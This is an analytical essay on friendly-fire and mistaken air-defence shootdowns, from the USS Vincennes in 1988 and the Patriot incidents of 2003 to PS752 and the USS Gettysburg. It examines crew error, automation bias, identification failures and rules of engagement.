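The wording of the warnings changed with the label. On the military distress frequency, the crew first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14". Cox counts seven warnings on that frequency and three on the international distress frequency, but none on air traffic control frequencies. The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers, and probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency. If so, this airliner was about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so the silence should hardly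 have counted as evidence.

At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Meanwhile one of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which sent books and loose equipment falling around the control room. From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed data about tracks to the senior officers, reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He repeated this at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting. The air-warfare officer next to Rogers passed the reports on. At 10:24, with the aircraft about ten miles away, Rogers turned the firing key.

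General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, calculated that 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for only about the last four minutes, and for most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to fire before it got close enough to launch a missile.

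### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

The ship's Aegis system kept a second-by-second record, which Fogarty's team compared with what Rogers had heard from his crew.

| | What Rogers heard | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A military code linked to F-14s | Only the Mode III code 6760 |
| Altitude in the last minute | Falling | Rising from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet |
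| Speed in the last minute | Increasing | Roughly steady at 370 to 385 knots |
| Position | Veering out of its route to attack | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from the centre |

The label "F-14" came from people, not from Aegis, which had measured everything correctly. As Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and its radar operators couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

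Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. Ding (2024) puts more blame on the technology and includes the shootdown among several military accidents in which software development choices set the users up to fail. The two views are compatible because Aegis had the right altitude but did not show it on the large displays Rogers was watching, so somebody had to read it off a small text display and say it aloud.

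The supervisor's trust in a single stray IFF reply is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which critics of military automation often warn about. In the final minute, however, the crew believed each other over the computer. The air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look, and he told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. They could all hear the same voice network, so all four may have been repeating a single error.

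Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the coordinator could report the opposite of what his console showed. They attributed it to "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening may reject or misread whatever doesn't fit. The coordinator was convinced from the Mode II report onwards that an F-14 was attacking, and Fogarty thought he had then distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article compares this to the Battle of Barking Creek in 1939, when British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes at close range. False radar returns had led the Spitfire pilots to expect 30 German aircraft, and they mistook the Hurricanes for them.

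Rogers had a different explanation, which Dotterway tested against the investigation's data. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474. When the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, the computer switched to that number without alerting the operators. The old number then went to an American attack jet that was descending far to the south-east. According to Rogers, he asked what 4474 was doing, and somebody typed in that number and read out the jet's data.

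The tapes partly support him. At about the right time, a crew member called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, much closer to that aircraft's speed than to the airliner's. Dotterway also fitted one straight line to the recorded altitudes and another to 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. The lines crossed a little over 20 miles from the ship, near where Rogers says he asked his question. This is weaker evidence because the memories were poor. Several people recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

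The mix-up probably happened, but it can explain only one wrong report at about 20 miles. The coordinator kept reporting a descent until the ship fired its missiles, even though his own console showed the airliner climbing. In the most likely account, which combines the two explanations, a misread number suggested a dive and the crew's expectations sustained that belief.

### Whether the errors decided the outcome

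Crist and Crowe agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal", and he sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for not checking it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have settled the issue. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still dive on the ship, and that the false reports had begun only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided. He added that Rogers already had permission to fire by then, at the press briefing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

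Having permission to fire does little to explain Rogers's decision, because he also had it at 20 miles and chose to wait. Between 20 miles and 10, he ran out of time and reports of a dive came in, and the two effects can't be fully separated. But Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. If somebody had told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet, he would have had a good reason to doubt that it was attacking when he most needed one. Crist seems right to have said only "may".

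Crowe wrote that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it in the same way. He meant this as a defence of the crew, but if it is true, it is also a serious criticism of the arrangement. The default label would have worked like a weapons-free order, and the ship could have shot down the airliner without anybody misreading anything.

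Crowe's reasoning also meant that almost nothing could have shown the airliner was harmless. He argued that an attacker might use a civil code or fly inside an air corridor as a disguise. The crew knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off, and they took silence as a bad sign. The Navy had no aircraft nearby to check visually, so the airliner's steady climb was about the only evidence left that could have helped it, and the crew got that wrong.

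The record suggests that Crowe overstated his case. The F-14 identification was one of Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement, and it convinced the coordinator that he was watching an attack. Even with the label, Rogers wanted more evidence at 20 miles. Fogarty's report mentions no shootdown among the 150 challenges of the previous month. The day before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halsey had warned away an Iranian F-14, although that pilot turned back, which Flight 655's pilot had no reason to do. The best evidence for Crowe comes from the battle in April, when the USS Wainwright fired on an Iranian aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching. So once ships were fighting, silence and a closing course could be enough for them to fire, though the aircraft in April really was a fighter.

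### The same aircraft seen from the USS Sides

The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft, and its officers had also heard that it was an F-14. The ship's captain, David Carlson, had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft. A fighter pilot should have reacted, but the aircraft did not. Two of his crew concluded from the track that it was a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular service, although the officer they say they told did not remember hearing this.

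According to Fogarty's report, Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat because of its expected passing distance from the Sides, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. Most of these reasons would have held even if the F-14 label had been correct. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed Aegis gave its crew a better picture. In the last minute, the Sides radioed its own warning, addressed to an aircraft using code 6760. A radio operator on the Vincennes was about to send a final warning but waited when he heard another ship's challenge.

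Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers because the aircraft wasn't flying straight at his ship and nobody was shooting at him. His example shows that the rules and the F-14 report did not force a captain to conclude that the aircraft was attacking, but not what he would have done in Rogers's place.

### How the Vincennes came to be in a battle

Crowe listed the gun battle first among the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". Cox, a Navy historian writing thirty years later, gives reasons to doubt that the battle was beyond Rogers's control. Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role, and his ship had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser". That morning he took it 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior countermanded the move. After the helicopter's report, he turned back and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Less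 did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to fire. Cox thinks the boats' burst of fire near the helicopter was probably a warning, and says they were not attacking any merchant ship at the time.

The public did not learn the Vincennes's true position at first. Reagan's report to Congress, summarised by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, placed both American ships in international waters. Crowe told the press the same about the Vincennes and later admitted that it was wrong. The Department of Defense left the true position out of the public version of the investigation. Cox describes film from a Navy camera team on board that shows confusion, shouting and cheering among the crew. Some other captains in the area thought Rogers had got himself into "a jam of his own making".

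The crew suspected the airliner largely because it appeared during a battle, but their captain had done much to bring that battle about, so the threat level excuses less than it otherwise would. He had treated an approach as a sign of hostile intent, as he later did with the aircraft.

The battle probably contributed more to the outcome than anything else. Without it, Rogers could have spent four minutes on the aircraft and would have had much less reason to connect it with an attack. The mistaken F-14 identification was the next most important factor because it gave the crew a specific attack to expect, although the Wainwright's example leaves open whether Rogers would have fired anyway. The default label made both errors harder to correct because it meant the aircraft was assumed hostile until shown to be harmless.

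The captain of the Stark had already been allowed to fire first, so the revised rules mattered less as a legal permission than as a signal to captains that failing to fire on an attacker was the mistake to avoid. The Navy's inquiry into the Stark said its captain had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". By contrast, Fogarty recommended no action against anyone on the Vincennes, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

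## When the computer's label unlocks the right to fire: Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system's computer produced the wrong labels, whereas on the Vincennes the crew had mislabelled an airliner whose height and speed Aegis measured correctly. On 23 March, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber after the system had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April, they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter when the system was showing a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Between them, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

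### What each label allowed

A Patriot radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it by its speed, height and path. The MIT professor Postol charted the paths he thought the software expected in Iraq in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. An aeroplane stays fairly low and level, while a ballistic missile climbs much higher and then falls steeply. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal, is harder to tell from an aeroplane. An aircraft usually launches it, and it descends towards the radar much like a jet landing nearby.

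The label also determined what the crew could do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned air-defence role but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crew would therefore normally leave a track labelled "aircraft" to others. If a track labelled "anti-radiation missile" was coming towards the battery, the battery was the presumed target and the crew could fire without asking permission.

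Either missile label also left the crew little time to decide. An Army briefing slide reproduced by Postol lists a flight time of about three to four minutes for Iraq's short-range Al-Samoud missile and an actual warning of 30 to 45 seconds. Waiting may help the crew identify an aircraft, which can turn away or answer a radio call, but with a ballistic missile it mostly uses up the time in which the battery could hit it.

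### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time it had just begun its descent, a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired. Their missile instantly killed both men on board the Tornado.

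The crew had obeyed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate American investigation also found that they had followed procedure and that there was no negligence. The British board blamed eight contributory factors, starting with the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had made these very broad to cover the many types available worldwide, because Patriot units serve all over the world, as McCarthy (2013) explains in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. A flight path that fits only missiles the enemy doesn't own is weak evidence of an attack, and the board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

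The Tornado's descent fitted the criteria, but a reply from its IFF equipment in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the label. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, yet there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The other Tornado presumably flew home by much the same path without being fired at.

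The lack of a reply was one of the criteria for the label, so the crew learned little when they queried the aircraft and got no answer. If they took the silence as confirmation, they were counting the same evidence twice. It is unclear from the inquiry whether they did.

The battery also had poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy points out that this left Mode 4 as the crew's only means of identification. The lack of Mode 1 codes made no difference if a power failure had disabled every mode, but the crew's lack of a view of the wider airspace probably did matter. The board thought a better view would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly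 aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Its summary doesn't give the length of delay needed or how much of the minute the crew used. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", which discouraged them from using the time they had.

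At first, many people blamed the dead airmen. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist embedded with Patriot units, recounts that another battery, known as Echo, heard this version of events. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The inquiry later found that the airmen had followed the published speed and height procedures and had not switched off their IFF. Blaming the airmen was dangerous because it gave other Patriot crews no reason to distrust their own screens.

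### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before any shot.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier from the area around Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events on the ground from a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected it too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports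 made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

Accounts differ on who decided to fire. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but Central Command gave no details.

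According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted to be prepared, and did not mean to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode they were in.

Hawley's account is probably the best. He led an Army review of both shootdowns, and he notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that his team read documents from the official inquiries. Riggs's unnamed Army sources had also compared the order to raise the launchers to cocking a gun, more than a decade before Hawley published his version. Central Command's summary fits his account if its writers treated that order as an order to fire, which in effect it was. The claim that an operator approved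 a recommended shot is harder to reconcile with his account.

Raising readiness while tightly controlling permission to fire is normally a low-risk precaution. In this case it was dangerous because, in automatic mode, only the launchers' standby status prevented a shot. The commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the officer making it apparently thought he was only raising readiness.

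### Where the false missile came from

The Patriot crews may have fired at a missile track that corresponded to nothing in the sky. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On his account, the interceptor flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker to look for a missile, and found White's F/A-18 instead. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but the summary doesn't explain how.

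Postol proposed a mechanism for such phantoms. Suppose two Patriot radars in the same operating mode are tracking one aircraft. The first radar sends a pulse and times the echo. If a pulse from the second radar also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later, the first radar may register it as an echo from something farther away. In Postol's example, the delay is 0.1 milliseconds. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves the distance to account for the round trip, so a phantom appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the phantom's apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

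If Postol is right, reports from several batteries were much weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the phantoms would appear where radars overlapped, which is also where several batteries could report the same track. According to Riggs, the symbol on Echo's screen meant that more than one battery was tracking the missile.

There is good evidence that false tracks were common. Riggs's team watched them appear in Kuwait before the invasion, where a Raytheon employee once burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the team they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* also mentions a "flurry of Patriot false targets" early in the 1991 war.

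Postol's mechanism has much less support, and he called it an informed guess. Hawley's mention of interference fits it but also fits other sources of stray signals. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for training. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working on the night of the shootdown, so there was little data to test the idea. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also picked up false tracks before the war, and it would help to know whether another Patriot radar was operating nearby. The mechanism also isn't needed to explain the Tornado case, because the aircraft's own descent met the computer's criteria.

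### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Fox News, citing Central Command, reported no casualties. Government Executive writes that the Patriot's crew had left it on automatic so that they could take cover, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The Defense Science Board records that the battery was in turn mistaken for an enemy missile site.

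The pilot was in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Equipment warned of an immediate threat, and the right of self-defence allowed an immediate response. In this case, the pilot fired a real American anti-radiation missile.

Many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile system, according to a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth that the newsletter Trench Art draws on. Some dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) or manoeuvred violently when a Patriot locked on to them. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot who damaged a Patriot radar didn't know it was American, but another F-16 pilot said it was "one radar they can't target us with any more". This escalation was within one side's forces and went no further than the damaged radar. Evasive flying may also make an aircraft look less like a friendly one on a Patriot's screen,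 although nobody has shown that this contributed to the second shootdown.

### What eleven engagements can show

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two that brought down friendly aircraft. In a 2007 report, Hawley calls it unacceptable that 18% of the engagements were mistakes. That share depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq happened to fire. If Iraq had fired ten times as many at defended areas and Patriot had hit them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2%, even though the software and crews would have been just as dangerous.

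The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 friendly flights, so the two losses amount to one per 20,500 flights. This is only a rough estimate of the chance that a friendly flight would be shot down, because many flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board thought the 60 or so batteries had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two losses are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were independent chance events, the rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 6,000 flights to one in 170,000.

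Even a low error rate is dangerous when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. In this war, a system that wrongly fired on one friendly flight in a thousand would have shot at 41 friendly aircraft and only nine missiles.

The computer mislabelled objects more often than Patriot batteries fired by mistake. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, while *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, by Boese, gives Central Command's count of real missiles as 15. Even if there were only 200 false tracks, more than nine in ten "ballistic missile" labels were false. That proportion is very uncertain, because the "hundreds" come from a single news investigation and many of the tracks may have vanished within seconds. But crews clearly dismissed, or never had to act on, far more false tracks than they fired at.

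The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so, and none did any damage. The board dealt with the friendly aircraft separately, and these figures are not a complete count of missed attacks. Boese quotes a spokesperson as saying that batteries held fire on the other six missiles because of where they were going to land. However, the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* finds that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait.

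The two missile labels also have very different records. Of the ten American engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, nine were against real ones. The war's only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew, though one engagement is too few to calculate a rate from. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. If so, that is a strong argument for firing quickly at ballistic missiles, but it does not justify the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

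### When the evidence also grants the permission

Before an air-defence crew fires, somebody normally has to establish that the target is hostile and somebody has to authorise the shot. If these are different people with different information, the second may catch the first one's mistake. In 2003, the computer's label was the main evidence that the Tornado was attacking, and under the self-defence rules it also gave the crew the right to act on that evidence alone.

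If the computer had correctly labelled the Tornado an aircraft, someone outside the battery, probably with a wider view of the airspace, would have decided whether to fire. The wrong label removed that protection when it was most needed, and it also imposed a deadline that left less time to discover the error. In the F/A-18 case, Riggs reports that operators could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

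Some circularity is unavoidable, because a crew under real attack may have no evidence except its own and no time to ask for approval. Hawley thinks the Air Force effectively took Patriot out of the fight when it withdrew the system's self-defence authority after the second shootdown, and that this did no harm only because no more missiles came.

A crew should need evidence besides the label before it fires, and that evidence helps only if it could come out differently when the label is wrong. The Tornado's lack of an IFF reply could not serve as a check because the label was partly based on it. Under Postol's theory, a matching report from a second Patriot would also be weak evidence. Data from a different kind of sensor, or word from a headquarters that knew a Tornado was due home, would have been far more useful.

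Even after the Army tightened its procedures, the computer's label still determined how much the system did on its own. Brookings cites a later Army manual under which crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce fratricide, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Read literally, the manual-mode rule would not have protected the Tornado, because the computer had not labelled it an aircraft.

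### Crew, software and rules

Patriot crews worked under conditions that favor automation bias. Hawley's 2007 report, quoting the classified Army inquiry, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, adds that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

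Two cases in which crews held fire are the best evidence that crews could have done better. About 100 miles south of Echo, the crew of Alpha battery saw the label on White's wingman change from unknown track to ballistic missile. According to Riggs, they had orders to launch, but officers waited to look at the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

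In both cases, the label permitted firing but did not require it. But neither is a fair comparison with the shootdowns, because Alpha was farther back and had more time, and Echo's officers had just learned what a false track could do. Their distrust was also risky, because if one of the 15 tracks had been real, they would probably have ignored it.

The crews also knew less than the Army did. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached training or procedures and that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) acknowledges that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about anomalies. It also reports that soldiers knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up and how these affected the air battle. Mode 4 was also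 known to be unreliable, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The board wanted operators to have more control, and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that this need not add much time. Hawley agrees that operators should decide, but he is more doubtful because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and catching its rare mistakes. The general who asked for his review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of missiles would need the automation and could do harm by trusting it too little.

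For the Tornado, the criteria and rules probably mattered more than the crew. The soldiers followed their training and orders, and to save the aircraft they would have had to doubt a warning that they were about to die. Criteria suited to Iraq's weapons might have kept the symbol off the screen. Responsibility for the F/A-18 is more evenly shared. The equipment produced the false track, but the missiles launched because an officer misunderstood what his order would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for him, which Hawley thought unwarranted, and Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action. Better training could have prevented that mistake, and so could a launcher that required a separate order to fire after being made ready.

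## Whether raised alert causes mistaken shootdowns: cases since 2019

Since 2019, forces on high alert have mistakenly shot down an Indian helicopter, a Ukrainian airliner and at least four American fighters. "High alert" covers several changes that tend to happen together. Commanders may widen the authority to fire, crews come to expect an attack, and the sky fills with missiles, drones and aircraft that overloaded or faulty equipment may fail to tell apart. Restricting authority prevents a shootdown only if wider authority helped to cause it, so it matters which of these changes contributed in each case.

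### Flight PS752, January 2020

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting the United States to hit back, Iran put its air defences on their highest level of alert. Just over four hours later, an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) launcher shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is the most detailed outside account. Its investigators had classified intelligence, but no access to the launcher or the man who fired.

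The launcher was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. According to Iran's final accident report, its crew moved it 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and left its direction system misaligned by 105 degrees (an earlier Iranian report gave 107). The airliner was climbing away from the airport, which lay south-east of the launcher, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

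At 6:13:56 the operator apparently mistook the aircraft for an incoming cruise missile. Iran says that he tried to report the target to his coordination centre at 6:14:19, that the message never arrived, and that he fired without an answer at 6:14:39 and again 30 seconds later. The commander of the IRGC's aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by these times he first fired 43 seconds after the apparent mistake.

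Iran maintains that it never delegated the authority to fire to individual operators. The Government of Canada found nothing to contradict this. It thought Iran had probably passed the authority further down than usual, as most militaries do on high alert, but that the operator was very unlikely to have been allowed to fire without approval. Authority to fire therefore probably stopped at least one level above him. Some doubt remains, because Iran has an obvious interest in blaming a junior man and its accident report left out the rest of the military's conduct. If Iran's account is right, the rules required a second person's approval, but the launcher did not enforce that requirement.

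There is better evidence that the expectation of attack mattered. Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". No American attack came, so the operator had been hearing false alarms for hours.

The misalignment made this expectation much more dangerous. Iran's planners had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "low" for departures from Tehran and "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border. The misalignment shifted PS752's apparent direction, in effect moving it from the low-risk group to the very-high-risk one. Controllers had also stopped using four airways near the border at about 5:15, so an operator who knew this would have had even less reason to expect an airliner from that side.

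A wrong bearing cannot fully explain the shootdown, though. Missile experts told the Canadian investigators that it should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, and PS752 was climbing normally. It isn't known how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. Inexperience may not explain the shootdown either, since the investigators had information suggesting that the operator was a trainer on the SA-15.

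Automation played a small part. The radar's software marks an object as a target when it meets certain criteria, but a person decided that this one was a cruise missile. An IFF query might have revealed his mistake, but Russian IFF sets may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and nobody outside Iran knows whether this launcher had a working set.

Iran's only safeguard for departing flights was a requirement that the military approve each one. PS752 received its clearance about 20 minutes before the first missile, but there is no sign that anyone told the launcher's crew. Iranian officials suggested that the operator could not reach his superiors because the network was overloaded, and the Government of Canada considered this plausible. If so, the alert directly weakened the safeguard, because a channel for approving shots is most likely to be overloaded when every unit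 needs it.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, aircraft from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman struck Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis, a rebel movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, fired back with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg expected. That night the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F fighters coming in to land on the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that one crew ejected just before a missile hit their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

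The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later, but the public accounts of it don't give the warning level or the rules of engagement. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers of the same type, gives both in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote the essay before the investigation came out and based it partly on unnamed informants. He writes that the warning was red and that the ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly", which amounts to weapons free.

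The Gettysburg's captain already had the authority to fire before the attack because his ship was the strike group's air-defence commander, though the admiral on the carrier could overrule him. If Eyer is right, the threat level had changed the standard of evidence but not who applied it. Even then, the rules did not oblige the captain to shoot. The investigators judged his decision wrong on the "totality of information" available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent".

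Much of the error probably came from a mistaken belief about what was in the air. Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and that somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Anyone sure that no friendly aircraft were still flying would need almost no further evidence to conclude that a fast object heading for the carrier was a missile. The crew then labelled the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles.

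The equipment that should have corrected them was failing. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, but the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The radar plane overhead also had problems. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shots.

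Automation mattered far more here than in Iran. According to Eyer, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. But a reply that gets lost in the ship's computers has the same effect as no reply, so this safeguard can fail when the equipment does. Eyer writes that one operator had earlier received a valid reply from the jet. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the system.

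Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. The crew read too much into the jets' silence because they believed the IFF set was working. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

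Lack of time does not seem to fully excuse the mistake. The investigation, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Eyer writes that at least one person said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. After the call "Stop shooting at us", the officer overseeing the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second shot had followed the first within about a minute.

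The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes poor cohesion and too little training together. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Such limited time together would have been a weakness at any threat level, although in peacetime it would more likely have caused a minor communication problem than a missile launch.

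### Srinagar, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is public about the other cases. On 27 February 2019, the day after India bombed a target inside Pakistan, the two countries' aircraft fought over Kashmir. During the fighting, an Indian surface-to-air missile hit an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. The head of the Indian Air Force, Rakesh Bhadauria, later called the shootdown a "big mistake". According to Indian press reports, an inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF was off and that the crew and ground staff had communicated badly. In 2023 a court martial recommended dismissing the air base's chief operations officer, which suggests that the air force thought he had broken the rules rather than that the rules had become too loose.

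On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that US Central Command attributed the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences, which normally suggests ground-based missiles. However, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible for Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (The War Zone, 2026) cites a report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

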